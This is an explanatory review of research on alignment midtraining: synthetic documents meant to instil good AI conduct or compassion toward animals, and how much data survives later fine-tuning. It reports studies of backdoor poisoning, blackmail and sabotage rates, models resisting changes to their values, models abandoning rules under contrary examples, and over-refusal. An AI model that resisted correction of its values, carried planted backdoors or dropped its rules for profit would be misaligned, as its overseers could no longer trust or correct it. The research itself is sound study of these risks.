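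Tice and colleagues also checked that the questions measure misalignment. GPT-5.2, an OpenAI model, chose the misaligned answer less than 1 percent of the time when told to be helpful, honest and harmless, and 99 percent of the time when told to imitate a misaligned AI. Models also chose the misaligned answer more often after they were fine-tuned on harmful advice. These checks show that the right answers are clear and that the test can detect a badly misaligned model, but not that a model that picks the right answer would also act on it when it has tools and a long task.

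The documents had little effect on the model's broader personality. Before post-training, the model trained on aligned documents scored lower on tests of manipulativeness and psychopathy, but post-training removed most of the difference. Its scores on five general traits, including openness and agreeableness, hardly changed. Together with OpenAI's results, this suggests the objection is largely right about how broadly the training affected the model, even though the model did more than memorize answers.

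### Whether larger models will treat the stories as fiction

A capable model may recognize that another language model wrote these documents, since the events in them appear nowhere else in its training data. It might then treat them as fiction and keep them separate from its beliefs about how real AI systems behave. Some critics also fear that a model would resent the attempt to shape its beliefs with invented evidence and become suspicious of its developers. This worry is speculative, and no experiment has yet shown such an effect.

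Developers could avoid the deception by stating in the documents that they are synthetic and explaining their purpose. The Anthropic experiment suggests that documents labeled this way could still work, because its stories were clearly fictional and still improved behavior. Kutasov and colleagues think that base models get many of their expectations about AI from science fiction. If so, a model can learn how an AI character behaves from a story it does not take as fact.

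But fiction doesn't always work. Tice and colleagues tried two collections of stories in midtraining. One contained 881 million tokens of classic novels rewritten to include a kind AI, such as a version of *Huckleberry Finn* with a loyal AI companion. The other had 346 million tokens of stories about a virtuous character named by a special token. Both did much worse than the documents based on the test scenarios. The researchers point out that most of the text in a long story is about plot, setting and other characters, and that the stories rarely involved high stakes. The 881 million tokens came from only 5,219 texts, so the token count is a poor guide to how many times the model encountered a relevant decision.

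The first worry also depends on how these effects change as models grow. In Minder and colleagues' experiments, the reflections were more useful in the larger model, but that model was still small by current standards, and the reflections were not stories. Kyle O'Brien, who worked on the study with Tice, says researchers still need to find out whether self-fulfilling effects become stronger or weaker in larger models.

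### One percent as a recipe

Neither Tice and colleagues nor OpenAI held the number of aligned documents constant while increasing the amount of other data. *Social Priors* (2026), which tested how descriptions of AI users affect a model's trust and cooperation, didn't do so either. It raised the share of antisocial documents within a fixed budget of about 43 million tokens, so the number of distinct ones rose too, and it made no claim about a minimum dose.

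One percent worked for Tice and colleagues, but no one has measured a threshold. For a developer with 10 trillion tokens of pretraining data, one percent would be 100 billion tokens of aligned documents. If the number of tokens matters rather than their share, the original 5.5 billion, about 0.055 percent of the data, would be enough. If documents added at the end work as well in a large model as they did in a small one, the figure could be 500 million tokens, or 0.005 percent. Tice and colleagues leave open whether a fixed quantity is enough. *Alignment midtraining for animals* (2026) tried a far smaller set of documents.

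Writing the extra documents would not cost much. Tice and colleagues paid about $500 for roughly a billion tokens, so 100 billion would cost about $50,000 at the same price. The documents' effect on the model's abilities could be a greater concern. In the same study, models trained on aligned documents scored 2 to 4 percentage points lower on average across seven tests of knowledge, reasoning and other skills. With one run per model, some of that drop may be chance. The model with 5.5 billion tokens of documents lost only about two points more than those with 500 million.

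## Compassion for animals taught with about 3,000 documents

In *Alignment midtraining for animals*, Brazilek and Tidmarsh (2026) trained a small model on roughly 3,000 documents, only about 5 million tokens, meant to make it more compassionate toward animals. On a test of animal welfare, it scored well above a model trained on questions and answers. They also argue that a small set of documents could influence much larger models, citing the backdoor experiments.

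The two researchers work at Compassion Aligned Machine Learning, or CaML. They chose animal welfare partly because ordinary post-training rarely deals with it, which makes the effect of new documents easier to see.

### The argument from backdoors

The researchers expect critics to object that a few thousand documents are too few to affect a leading model. They reply that Souly and colleagues needed only a few hundred examples to create a simple backdoor at every model size. They concede that a general value such as compassion may need more data, but add that compassion conflicts less with ordinary fine-tuning than producing gibberish does.

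That last point doesn't account for the trigger phrase, which never appears in ordinary fine-tuning data. Compassion has no such trigger, and the model should show it in conversations about recipes, farming and pest control, where many ordinary answers never mention the animals. In the toy model's terms, f could easily be larger for compassion, even though gibberish is the stranger behavior.

The researchers also note that Tice and colleagues changed a model's behavior with documents that made up about 1 percent of its training data. This shows that a small share can work, but it doesn't show that the number of documents needed stays constant as models or datasets grow.

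### The documents and the test

Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, a small Google model, wrote the documents from a template that combined 50 institutions, 40 subject areas, 8 document types and 7 styles of reasoning. The documents included policy memos, research abstracts and news articles. They described concern for animal welfare as a practice of competent institutions that leads to better results, and none of them told the reader to care about animals. They also cited an invented research finding that an AI assistant's usual training in helpfulness and honesty leads it to empathize with animals and other non-human beings.

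For comparison, the researchers made a set of questions and answers in which one AI played a user asking about a randomly chosen animal and another gave a compassionate answer. The researchers then trained a separate copy of Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, which had already been through post-training, on each dataset. They used LoRA, a method that trains a small set of added weights and leaves the original weights unchanged.

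The paper gives inconsistent figures for the number of documents. The abstract gives 3,000, the list of contributions 2,700, and the methods section 2,500, of which 2,200 were for training and 300 for testing. Brazilek and Tidmarsh say in a summary on the Effective Altruism Forum that they generated 2,500 documents and trained on about 2,700. The main comparison therefore used somewhere between 2,200 and 3,000 documents, and the model may have seen each one twice. The uncertainty hardly affects the comparison with 250 backdoor documents, but it would matter to anyone trying to measure a threshold.

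The test has 26 questions. In one, a city wants to move a colony of foxes out of a park and asks for good strategies. Another language model grades each answer on whichever of 13 criteria apply, such as whether it offers less harmful alternatives. A model that refuses to discuss the subject scores poorly. The researchers ran the test 30 times for each model, which reduces random variation in the answers but can't make up for the small number of questions. They had not yet checked the grader against human judges.

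The model trained on documents scored 76.8 percent, and the one trained on questions and answers scored 40.4 percent. Both had about 2,500 training examples, but the first model learned from every token of its documents, 5.12 million in all. The second learned only from the answers, which averaged 74 tokens each and totaled 0.19 million. It would have needed about 69,000 question-and-answer pairs to match the first model's total. The higher score could therefore be due to the use of documents or to training on 27 times as many tokens. Elsewhere the paper puts the document set at 3 million tokens, which would still be 16 times as many.

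Some of the improvement on this test can also come from the model learning to answer questions at all. The base version of Llama 3.1 8B scored 10 percent, and training it on 5,000 general examples with little about animals raised that to 17 or 20 percent, depending on the dataset.

The model that wrote the documents mattered too. Base Llama scored 46.7 percent after training on 1,000 documents from Gemini, and 37 or 38 percent after training on 1,000 documents that Grok 4 Fast or Claude Haiku 4.5 wrote from the same template. The researchers trained only one model on each set, so part of this difference may be chance.

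### Compassion for humans

To check whether the subject of the documents mattered, the researchers trained another copy of Llama on 2,700 documents about urban density, made the same way. They gave both models a short test on compassion for people and other topics, such as whether an AI should seek power. In one question, a user is tired of a homeless person asking for money and wants to make it stop.

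The animal-welfare model showed significantly more compassion for humans, although its documents never mentioned them. It kept this advantage after a small amount of ordinary fine-tuning. This result is better evidence of a general value than the animal test alone, because the model could not have copied the answers from its documents. But the test was small, and the researchers report that models with so little fine-tuning often produced gibberish or switched to other languages.

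The model also changed in ways the researchers did not intend. It deferred less to users and was more reluctant to accept changes to its own values, including offers to trade some of its abilities for more compassion. The researchers suggest that the documents may have made the model less corrigible, meaning less willing to accept correction, but a standard test of corrigibility showed no change.

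### Learning a value and keeping it

The researchers then fine-tuned the two original models on general instruction data that had nothing to do with animals.

| Unrelated examples | Trained on documents | Trained on questions and answers |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 76.8% | 40.4% |
| 2,500 | 47.9% | 41.7% |
| 5,000 | 52.2% | 51.7% |

The first 2,500 unrelated examples removed most of the gap, and after 5,000 it was no longer statistically significant. The model trained on animal-welfare documents still led in the comparison with urban density, by 55.7 to 44.8 percent. The documents evidently had some lasting effect, but by then it was no greater than the effect of question-and-answer training with a small fraction of the text.

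Oddly, the second model became more compassionate as it trained on unrelated data. The researchers suspect this had to do with differences in format between their question-and-answer pairs and the general data. If so, the first model's decline may reflect a change in how it answered questions as well as a loss of compassion.

About 3,000 documents were enough to teach the value if success is measured right after training, which is the least demanding standard. The number needed for the value to persist depends on the training that follows and could be much larger. Five thousand examples is very little post-training. Tice and colleagues fine-tuned their models on 2.15 million conversations, more than 400 times as many.

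*Alignment midtraining for animals* responds to this concern by saying that an AI company would also use far more documents. That may be true, but the response assumes that the documents' share of the data matters. If only their number mattered, 3,000 would be enough however much fine-tuning followed.

Tice and colleagues found that much of their documents' effect survived post-training. Brazilek and Tidmarsh think the order of training may explain the difference in results, because they added documents to a model that had already been through post-training, while Tice and colleagues trained theirs from scratch. The amount of text may also explain it, since even Tice and colleagues' smallest set had about 100 times as many tokens.

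The kind of later data also matters. In *Helpfulness Hurts*, Seawell, Brazilek and Tidmarsh (2026) took a version of Llama 3.1 8B trained on 3,000 compassion documents and trained copies of it further in different ways. They tested the copies on 30 English questions from a newer version of the animal welfare test.

| Further training | Score |
|---|---|
| None | 60.2% |
| Fine-tuning on 5,000 general helpfulness examples | 35.7% |
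| Fine-tuning on 5,000 coding examples | 65.2% |
| Reinforcement learning on 1,500 helpfulness prompts | 15.4% |
| Reinforcement learning on 1,500 coding prompts | 30.3% |

The number and share of compassion documents were the same in both fine-tuning runs, but one kind of data cut the score by nearly 25 points and the other left it about the same. In the toy model, this would mean a much larger f for the helpfulness data. A developer who counts only the training tokens after the documents could badly misjudge how much of the value will survive.

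But the helpfulness examples may have made the model worse in general. The test includes control questions, which check that a model doesn't extend moral concern to things that clearly can't feel. The model passed 56 percent of these before fine-tuning, 22 percent after the helpfulness examples and 78 percent after the coding examples. Seawell and colleagues had no comparison model given the same fine-tuning without the compassion documents, so they can't fully separate a loss of compassion from a loss of ability.

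The reinforcement learning results are harder to interpret because the two runs used different reward models, the systems that score responses. These results also conflict with the earlier paper, in which ordinary fine-tuning greatly reduced compassion but reinforcement learning did not.

### How the effect changes with the amount of text

In an earlier experiment, reported in June 2025, CaML trained models on 0, 3,000, 6,000 or 12,000 compassion documents and then gave them typical fine-tuning. Compassion scores rose with the number of documents, but by less with each increase. If the amount of fine-tuning was the same each time, the documents' share of the data rose along with their number.

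In *Bioalignment*, Northen and Wang (2026) ran a similar test on a different attitude. They wanted models to see more promise in biological solutions to engineering problems. Each of their 50 prompts described a problem, such as finding a light material stronger than carbon fiber. It then listed three biological sources of ideas, such as the mantis shrimp's club, and three synthetic ones, such as computer simulation. The model estimated the probability that each source would lead to something better than the best current option. Its score was the average probability for the biological sources minus the average for the synthetic ones.

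Llama 3.2 3B Instruct scored −0.141 before this training, a clear preference for synthetic sources. The researchers trained it on different fractions of a 22-million-token corpus taken from 6,636 scientific papers. About a third of the training examples were questions and answers, and the rest were raw text.

| Fraction of the corpus | Tokens | Final score | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25% | 5.5 million | −0.009 | +0.132 |
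| 50% | 11 million | +0.041 | +0.182 |
| 75% | 16.5 million | +0.029 | +0.170 |
| 100% | 22 million | +0.032 | +0.173 |

A quarter of the corpus produced about three-quarters of the change that the whole corpus did. The remaining differences are small compared with the noise. The researchers tested the model every 100 steps during training. Its score rose to +0.063 within 200 steps, then moved between −0.052 and +0.043 for the next 900. The ranking of the four fractions could therefore have been different if training had stopped at another point.

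The flat part of this curve gives little information about the minimum, because the smallest amount tested, 5.5 million tokens, already produced most of the change. Any threshold is below that amount. The researchers made three passes through the data, so even in that run the model trained on 16.5 million tokens in total. They also moved Qwen2.5 3B by +0.054 with 544 question-and-answer examples, or about 0.5 million tokens, but the two results can't be compared directly because the model, the learning rate and the mix of data were all different.

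Question-and-answer data worked better than raw text here, unlike in the animal study. Llama reached +0.102 with questions and answers alone and −0.008 with raw text alone. However, what appears to be the same mixed setup scored +0.028 in one comparison and +0.082 in another, so the advantage of one format over the other is uncertain. Northen and Wang measured only stated probabilities and did not test whether the new preference affects a model's decisions or lasts through further training.

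### Larger models

Neither the animal study nor the biology study tested whether larger models need more documents, but another experiment from CaML gives slight evidence that they might. In *Assert, don't describe*, Brazilek and Dunn (2026) fine-tuned Llama 3.2 1B and Mistral 7B on sets of 100 passages about animals, each about 140 characters long. They wrote the sets in pairs, and the two sets in each pair differed in one feature, such as whether the passages used moral words like "cruel." They then measured how strongly each model preferred an answer that favored animal welfare over one that acknowledged the concern but reached a different conclusion.

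Moral vocabulary strengthened this preference by 0.174 in the smaller model but only 0.073 in the larger one. Confident rather than tentative wording strengthened it by 0.192 in the smaller model and by a statistically insignificant 0.013 in the larger one. The five features with the largest effects on Llama all had less effect on Mistral. Brazilek and Dunn suggest that 100 passages are close to the minimum for shifting a model of Mistral's size.

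If so, the number needed rises with model size, whereas in the backdoor experiments it stayed about the same. But Llama and Mistral differ in more than size, since they come from different developers. Some other features, including the severity of the harm described, affected both models about equally. Before any fine-tuning, both models preferred the pro-welfare answer on 48 of the 50 questions, so the experiment mostly measured changes in an attitude they already had.

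The two main studies lead to very different estimates of how much data the largest models would need. If Brazilek and Tidmarsh's argument from backdoors is right, a set not much larger than theirs might be enough. Northen and Wang suggest that 100 to 500 million tokens may be enough, 18 to 91 times the amount that worked on their 3-billion-parameter model. If the requirement grew in proportion to model size, that range would be enough for models of roughly 55 to 270 billion parameters.

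Neither study provides evidence for one estimate over the other. Both show that a few million tokens can shift a small model's stated values, but neither mixed the same documents into increasing amounts of other data or tested them on a range of model sizes. Researchers could start by training the 8- and 70-billion-parameter versions of Llama 3.1 on the same sets of 100, 300, 1,000 and 3,000 compassion documents, then repeat each run with ten times as much unrelated text mixed in.

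## A trading rulebook overturned by 164 contrary examples

The documents in *Alignment midtraining for animals* lost much of their effect after a few thousand fine-tuning examples unrelated to animals. *Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining* tested what happens when a small part of the fine-tuning data contradicts the documents. After training on 190 million tokens about rules for assigning work fairly, a model followed the rules in 90 percent of test cases. When the researchers replaced 164 of its 8,192 fine-tuning examples with ones that favored profit, the rate fell to 13 percent.

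### The charter and the cheapest crew

The experiment is set in a fictional world where an AI clerk assigns trading voyages to ships' crews. The clerk can choose a crew in two ways.

One way to assign a crew to a voyage is to follow a charter that shares out the work fairly. A crew qualifies if its skill is at least equal to the voyage's difficulty, it has made fewer than three voyages that week, and it has any specialty the voyage requires. The voyage goes to the qualified crew with the fewest voyages that year, and three further rules break ties. Price plays no part. The other way is to maximize profit by choosing the cheapest crew, since each voyage pays a fixed amount.

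In one fine-tuning example, a voyage of difficulty 4 needs three sailors for five days. Five crews bid, and only one, Kest, has enough skill. Kest is also the cheapest, at 405 coins compared with 510 for the next crew. Kest is the right answer under either rule, so the example doesn't reveal the clerk's motive. The researchers call such examples ambiguous. They could also change the prices so that the two rules lead to different crews. A contrary example does this and gives the answer that goes against the model's documents.

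### Three stages of training

In midtraining, each model trained on invented memos, audits, incident reports and other office documents in which AI clerks follow the charter. About half the documents worked through a specific case, and the rest only described the practice. Other copies trained on documents about profit-seeking clerks, and control copies trained only on ordinary text.

In the second stage, the models trained on 100 million tokens of general instruction data. In the third, they trained for two passes on 8,192 voyage assignments. Most answers named the chosen crew without a reason. The researchers then tested the models on voyages where the two rules lead to different crews.

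The experiments used Gemma 3 models with 4, 12 and 27 billion parameters, and GLM-4.5-Air, an open Chinese model with about 110 billion parameters. The midtraining text ranged from 1 million to 1 billion tokens, counting each document four times because the models trained on it four times. The 190 million tokens of charter text therefore came from 47,633 documents containing 47.5 million tokens.

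The table shows how often GLM chose the charter's crew after midtraining on 190 million tokens of documents. Otherwise, it chose the cheapest crew, chose some other crew or gave an unreadable answer.

| Midtraining documents | Ambiguous examples only | With 164 profit examples | With 164 charter examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| About the charter | 90% | 13% | 92% |
| Ordinary text | 37% | 5% | 77% |
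| About profit | 5% | 0% | 38% |

In the reverse test, the model trained on profit documents chose the cheapest crew 92 percent of the time after ambiguous examples, and 46 percent when 164 of the examples favored the charter. The paper calls this a reversal too, but the model still chose the charter's crew less often, 38 percent of the time. The profit documents evidently made the model somewhat resistant to these examples, since the control followed the charter 77 percent of the time after the same 164. The charter documents produced much less resistance. Profit may be the easier rule to return to, because even the control model preferred the cheapest crew after ambiguous examples.

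A developer who only talked to the model would have missed the change. With or without the profit examples, the charter-trained model's answers showed about the same knowledge of the rules and stated a preference for following rules over making money about as often. But with the profit examples, it abandoned the charter more readily as the price difference grew. In a related test on the 27-billion-parameter Gemma models, a reminder to follow the charter made no significant difference unless it spelled out the rules.

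### The size of the contrary set

The paper gives three different totals for the length of the 164 contrary examples: 45,000, 80,000 and 180,000 tokens. Each fine-tuning example has 300 to 1,200 tokens, so 164 of them should contain between about 49,000 and 197,000. The 45,000 figure is slightly too low, but either of the others could be right.

The models were trained to predict only the answers, which make up about 2 percent of each example. The answers total roughly 900 to 3,600 tokens per pass, compared with 190 million tokens of charter documents.

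Measured in updates, the imbalance between the charter documents and the profit examples is about six to one rather than thousands to one. Midtraining on 190 million tokens of documents, mixed with an equal amount of ordinary text, took about 1,450 updates. Fine-tuning took 512 updates, with 32 examples in each batch. If the examples were in random order, about 240 of those updates would have included at least one profit example.

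### More documents and larger models

The researchers repeated the experiment with different models and amounts of midtraining. Each percentage below is the rate of choosing the charter's crew.

| Model | Midtraining tokens | Control, ambiguous examples | Charter documents, ambiguous examples | Charter documents, 164 profit examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 4B | 50 million | 9% | 12% | 12% |
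| Gemma 3 12B | 1 million | 21% | 18% | 7% |
| Gemma 3 12B | 5 million | 29% | 39% | 7% |
| Gemma 3 12B | 19 million | 18% | 49% | 9% |
| Gemma 3 12B | 50 million | 22% | 65% | 9% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 5 million | 40% | 48% | 5% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 19 million | 32% | 46% | 6% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 50 million | 26% | 62% | 8% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 190 million | 43% | 75% | 5% |
| GLM-4.5-Air | 20 million | 53% | 84% | 15% |
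| GLM-4.5-Air | 190 million | 37% | 90% | 13% |
| GLM-4.5-Air | 1 billion | Not tested | 89% | 17% |

When all the fine-tuning examples were ambiguous, more charter documents generally made the models follow the charter more often, but no amount had much effect on the smallest model. GLM did better with 20 million tokens than the 27-billion-parameter Gemma did with 190 million, although the 20-million-token run used a slightly different training recipe.

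Once the fine-tuning data included 164 profit examples, neither more documents nor a larger model helped much. Increasing the charter text from 20 million tokens to 1 billion raised GLM's rate only from 15 to 17 percent. The researchers trained most of these models only once, and the controls varied by up to 17 points within a single model size, so small differences in the table may be due to chance.

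In the results with ambiguous examples, the rate at which the 12-billion-parameter Gemma followed the charter rose from 18 to 65 percent as the amount of midtraining data grew, although charter documents always made up about half of that data. This suggests that their share of midtraining wasn't all that mattered. The number of charter documents may explain the rise, but the larger sets also gave the model more updates and made up a larger share of all the training after pretraining, because the instruction data stayed at 100 million tokens.

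### Whether 164 examples or 2 percent did the damage

The researchers always used 8,192 fine-tuning examples, so 164 contrary examples were always 2 percent of the total. They never tested the same number of contrary examples in a larger or smaller dataset.

The full results also include no tests with between zero and 164 contrary examples, so a few dozen might have been enough. When the training data mixed about 820 profit examples and 820 charter examples with ambiguous ones, most of the effect of GLM's midtraining disappeared.

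The 164 profit examples made up only 2 percent of the data, but they were the only ones that showed which rule to follow, because the other 8,028 fit both rules. Adding more ambiguous examples would not have contradicted them, which is a reason to expect the number of profit examples to matter more than their share. But ambiguous examples may also strengthen whichever rule the model already uses, in which case adding more could protect the charter. Researchers could test this by mixing the same 164 profit examples into 80,000 and 800,000 ambiguous ones.

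### Rules that fine-tuning never demonstrated

Developers hope that documents will teach a model to behave well in situations that can't be demonstrated. To test this, the researchers used fine-tuning examples that all favored the charter but never depended on two of its seven rules for choosing a crew (the limit of three voyages a week and one of the tiebreakers). The models learned the five demonstrated rules almost perfectly, even without charter documents.

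On voyages decided by one of the other two rules, the documents raised GLM's rate of choosing the right crew from 19 to 53 percent, but raised the 27-billion-parameter Gemma's only from 26 to 37 percent. Both increases are modest, given that the models had trained on documents about all seven rules.

Much of the benefit came from documents that worked through a case. The gains shrank in both models when general descriptions of the same total length replaced the worked cases for the two missing rules. The paper says the gains fell "by a factor of 0.73" for GLM and 0.35 for Gemma, but these figures could be either the fraction of the gain that was lost or the fraction that was left.

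The 12-billion-parameter Gemma gave a clearer result. After training on 50 million tokens of the usual documents and then on ambiguous examples, it followed the charter 65 percent of the time, compared with 22 percent for the control. When none of the documents contained worked cases, the rate was 37 percent. About two-thirds of the gain therefore depended on the worked cases, although the number of tokens and their share of the data were the same with or without them.

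Fine-tuning can also weaken rules that are missing from its examples. In a second fictional setting, the researchers wrote documents about an invented programming language, "Python 4," and fine-tuned models on programs that used only four of its eight unusual rules. The table shows how often GLM used the other four in test problems designed to require them.

| Midtraining tokens about Python 4 | Before these examples | After 256 examples | After 1,024 examples |
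|---|---|---|---|
| 40 million | 41% | 28% | 11% |
| 200 million | 75% | 68% | 50% |

About a tenth of the fine-tuning examples were general conversations, and the programs left the four missing rules unused but never broke them. Unlike in the trading experiment, more documents helped the model retain what it had learned. Adding documents may therefore give a developer some protection when fine-tuning examples don't use a rule, even if it gives little when they contradict one.

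### Reinforcement learning on ambiguous tasks

The researchers also replaced fine-tuning with reinforcement learning, using a different model, Gemma 4 26B. They trained its base version on the documents and added the resulting weight changes to the public chat version. Every task was ambiguous, so the model could earn the reward by following either rule.

In the full results, the model with charter documents followed the charter 40 percent of the time after ordinary fine-tuning, compared with 20 percent for the control. The main text gives a larger difference of 34 percent. After reinforcement learning without written reasoning, the difference was only 8 percent, and both models usually chose the cheapest crew. The control had less midtraining, so the comparison is not quite even.

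When the model reasoned before answering, the documents gave a moderate benefit, which declined slightly during reinforcement learning. The model sometimes quoted the charter word for word in its reasoning, used it to narrow the choice, and then picked the cheapest crew anyway.

This loss occurred without any contrary examples. Similarly, the effects of OpenAI's 340 million tokens of documents mostly faded outside multiple-choice tests after training on reasoning problems. If a model can earn the same reward by acting on either of two motives, training on that reward doesn't selectively preserve the one its developer prefers.

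### Two more encouraging studies

Li, Wichers and colleagues had reported better results in *Model Spec Midtraining*. According to The Decoder's *AI models follow their values better when they first learn why*, the researchers trained one model on documents that explained certain cheese preferences, such as liking cream cheese but not Brie, by pro-American values, and an identical model on documents that explained them by affordability. They then fine-tuned both models on the same cheese preferences. The first became more pro-American on policy questions, while the second came to prefer accessible products in areas such as art and fashion.

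Like the ambiguous voyages, the cheese examples fit more than one motive. *Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining* tried to reproduce the result in six models by testing whether the documents had a larger effect when the cheese examples followed them. The evidence for this was clear in six of twelve comparisons and marginal in one. There was no significant difference in the other five.

Li, Wichers and colleagues also tested whether training a model on documents about a set of values would reduce its harmful actions as an agent. Their fine-tuning set had 9,963 examples that followed those values and included reasoning. Qwen2.5 32B's rate of harmful actions was 68 percent before this training, 48 percent after fine-tuning alone and 5 percent with both the documents and fine-tuning.

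In the reproduction, the rate after both was 6 percent. It rose to 31 percent when 2 percent of the fine-tuning examples, about 200, contradicted the values, and to 67 percent when 20 percent did. Without the documents, the rate was already 65 percent when 2 percent of the examples were contrary. The documents therefore protected the model substantially here, perhaps because the other 98 percent of examples clearly supported the values instead of being ambiguous. Qwen3 32B was less sensitive and returned to its original rate only when 80 percent of the examples were contrary. The total number of examples was again constant, so neither model's results can separate the effect of the number of contrary examples from the effect of their share.

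Kutasov and colleagues, whose 14 million tokens of stories reduced blackmail and sabotage, also trained on much larger sets of documents, including one with more than 300 million tokens about Anthropic's constitution, some of it fiction. Adding about 12,000 stories, or 30 million tokens, to other constitution documents reduced misconduct by a further factor of 1.3 to 3. Many of these stories were about ordinary difficult conversations, and they described the AI's reasons as well as its actions.

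None of the later training they describe was meant to contradict the documents. The benefits survived reinforcement learning in three differently fine-tuned models, but that reinforcement learning rewarded harmless behavior. The trading experiment doesn't conflict with this result, because its later training worked against the documents.

The same study shows that direct examples don't always have much effect. Kutasov and colleagues fine-tuned Claude Sonnet 4 on about 10,000 transcripts in which an assistant declined to misbehave in situations much like those in the test. These 30 million tokens lowered the misconduct rate only from 22 to 15 percent. Transcripts in which the assistant also reasoned about its values lowered it to about 3 percent, or 1 percent with 85 million tokens. Just 3 million tokens of advice to users facing ethical dilemmas worked about as well as the 85 million tokens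 of transcripts with reasoning, even though the advice was less like the test.

### Why so few examples can have such a large effect

Part of the explanation may be that a model learns most from answers it doesn't expect. In fine-tuning, the loss on an answer is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave it. Suppose a charter-trained model gives the answers to ambiguous examples a probability of 99 percent and the answers to profit examples 7 percent. The loss is then about 0.01 for each ambiguous example and 2.7 for each profit example. Although the profit examples are only 2 percent of the set, they account for about 84 percent of the total loss:

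(164 × 2.7) / (164 × 2.7 + 8,028 × 0.01) ≈ 0.84

These probabilities are illustrative, and the proportion would change during training, but they suggest why more charter documents might not help. If extra midtraining lowered the probability of the profit answer from 7 percent to 0.1 percent, the loss on each profit example would rise from 2.7 to 6.9. The model would have to change more to give the profit answer, but each example would also change it more.

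The same reasoning may explain why the 10,000 transcripts of good conduct had so little effect. The responses came from Claude and were probably much like what the model would have written anyway, so it had less to learn from them.

The profit examples also had the same form as the test. They taught the model what to write after a list of crews and prices, whereas the charter documents mostly taught it to predict memos and reports about clerks. Google DeepMind's *Synthetic document finetuning for instilling positive traits* describes a similar gap in Gemini 3 Flash. At first, models trained on documents about Gemini's good traits could list those traits but did not reliably show them in conversation. Fine-tuning on chat examples changed behavior more, and improved documents often added to the benefit.

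Direct examples can also teach too broad a lesson. Google DeepMind's researchers trained Gemini on examples of unclear requests where the right response was to ask for clarification. It then asked for clarification even when the question was "What is 1+1?" Each example was reasonable, but the set contained too few cases where the model should just answer.

Contrary examples may have less effect if the training documents explain them in advance. O'Brien and colleagues trained a 120-billion-parameter model on 300 million tokens of documents about AI systems that behave badly only in a special mode, marked by a new token. They then fine-tuned the model on 18,447 conversations containing harmful advice, using a prompt that put it in that mode.

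When tested without the token, the model gave harmful advice 21 percent of the time, compared with 49 percent for a model fine-tuned with the same prompts but without the documents. The documents had partly confined the bad behavior to the special mode, even though every fine-tuning conversation contained that behavior. The method did not work reliably in models with 30 and 550 billion parameters. Instructing the 120-billion-parameter model to give harmful advice during fine-tuning, with no special documents, did more to prevent such advice afterward.

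## How to set a budget for alignment data

A developer planning a larger training run has to decide how much alignment data to prepare. The simplest rules are to keep the same number of examples, keep the same share of tokens, or include enough examples to outweigh the data that teaches the opposite behavior. Each rule is right under certain conditions, some of which the developer can check with small experiments.

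### Three budgeting rules

A fixed number of examples is enough if the added data barely weakens the behavior, the examples come often enough or late enough that the model retains their effect at the end of training, and the new model learns at least as much from each example as the old one did. Backdoors with a unique trigger met these conditions at every size that Souly and colleagues tried. Using a fixed number requires the least work, but if the conditions don't hold, the behavior will be weaker in the larger model, and the developer may discover this only after paying for the training run.

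A fixed share gives more protection against dilution. It works as long as the number of examples needed grows no faster than the dataset and the new data resembles the old. Some knowledge, such as the invented biographies, also seems to need a minimum share however long training lasts. But if a behavior needs only a fixed number of examples, a fixed share adds more and more unnecessary ones as the dataset grows, which can cause over-refusal or crowd out more useful data.

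Under the third rule, the budget depends on the number of contrary examples, not on the amount of unrelated data. In the regression illustration, a model needed a fixed number of good examples plus one more for each contrary example with the same trigger. To use this rule, a developer has to find the contrary examples and estimate how many good ones offset each. The good and contrary examples also have to be comparable, since 190 million tokens of documents about a charter did not offset 164 contrary fine-tuning examples. The main danger is overlooking contrary data that looks harmless, such as confident guesses at questions the model can't answer.

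The share of training data devoted to a behavior may affect its side effects more than the behavior itself. In *Manacá-1B-Instruct-2*, Menezes, Cardoso and Porto (2026) fine-tuned a small Brazilian-Portuguese model on 1,539 refusals, 280 helpful answers to benign requests and varying amounts of general data. As general data rose from 10 to 60 percent of the set, the refusals' share fell from about 76 to 34 percent. The model still refused at least 14 of 16 harmful test requests at every mix. But the number of harmless requests it refused fell from 11 of 34 to 2 when half the set was general data, then rose to 4 at 60 percent.

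The result suggests that share matters more for over-refusal than for refusal. But the refusals' share fell by only a little more than half, 1,539 refusals may have been far more than the model needed, and there was only one run per mixture.

The best share also differs between models. *Arabic Safety Alignment as Selective Refusal* (2026) compared mixtures of refusals and helpful answers. When refusals made up 5 percent of the data, the model ALLaM refused 92 percent of harmful requests and 18 percent of harmless ones. Fanar refused 79 percent of harmful requests and 9 percent of harmless ones, and needed a larger share of refusals. The amount of training also varied, so these figures are only a rough guide.

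### A corpus that grows from 550 billion to 15 trillion tokens

Tice and colleagues trained on about 550 billion tokens, about 1 percent of which came from documents about well-behaved AI. Suppose a developer wants the same effect in a model trained on 15 trillion tokens, about 27 times as many.

| Rule | Tokens needed at 550 billion | Tokens needed at 15 trillion | Share of the larger corpus |
|---|---|---|---|
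| Fixed share of 1% | 5.5 billion | 150 billion | 1% |
| Fixed number of tokens | 5.5 billion | 5.5 billion | 0.037% |
| Enough to outweigh contrary text | 1.05 billion | 15.5 billion | 0.10% |
| 250 backdoor documents | 420,000 | 420,000 | 0.0000028% |

The third row is an illustration that assumes 0.1 percent of each corpus shows AI misbehaving, and that the developer needs one token of good conduct for each of those tokens, plus another 500 million. If the new text were mostly source code, it would add much less misbehavior to outweigh, and the requirement might hardly grow. The requirement could also grow more slowly than the corpus for other reasons. With γ = 0.5, for example, 5.5 billion tokens would become about 29 billion.

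At 730 tokens per document, 150 billion tokens is about 205 million documents. Generating them would be inexpensive, but making them all different would be hard. A developer who reused the original 7.5 million documents would repeat each one about 27 times. The extra text could also reduce the model's abilities, which fell slightly even in the smaller experiment.

Keeping the 5.5 billion tokens avoids those problems but risks a weaker effect, because the documents' share of the data would be 27 times smaller. The developer could reduce this risk by placing many of them near the end of pretraining, as the original study suggests, but would need to check that this works on the new model.

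The 420,000 tokens were enough to teach a very simple behavior, but no one has tested whether they would be enough even for that behavior in such a large corpus. A developer who used this figure for honesty would be guessing that it holds for both a different behavior and a larger corpus.

### What developers of open models allocate

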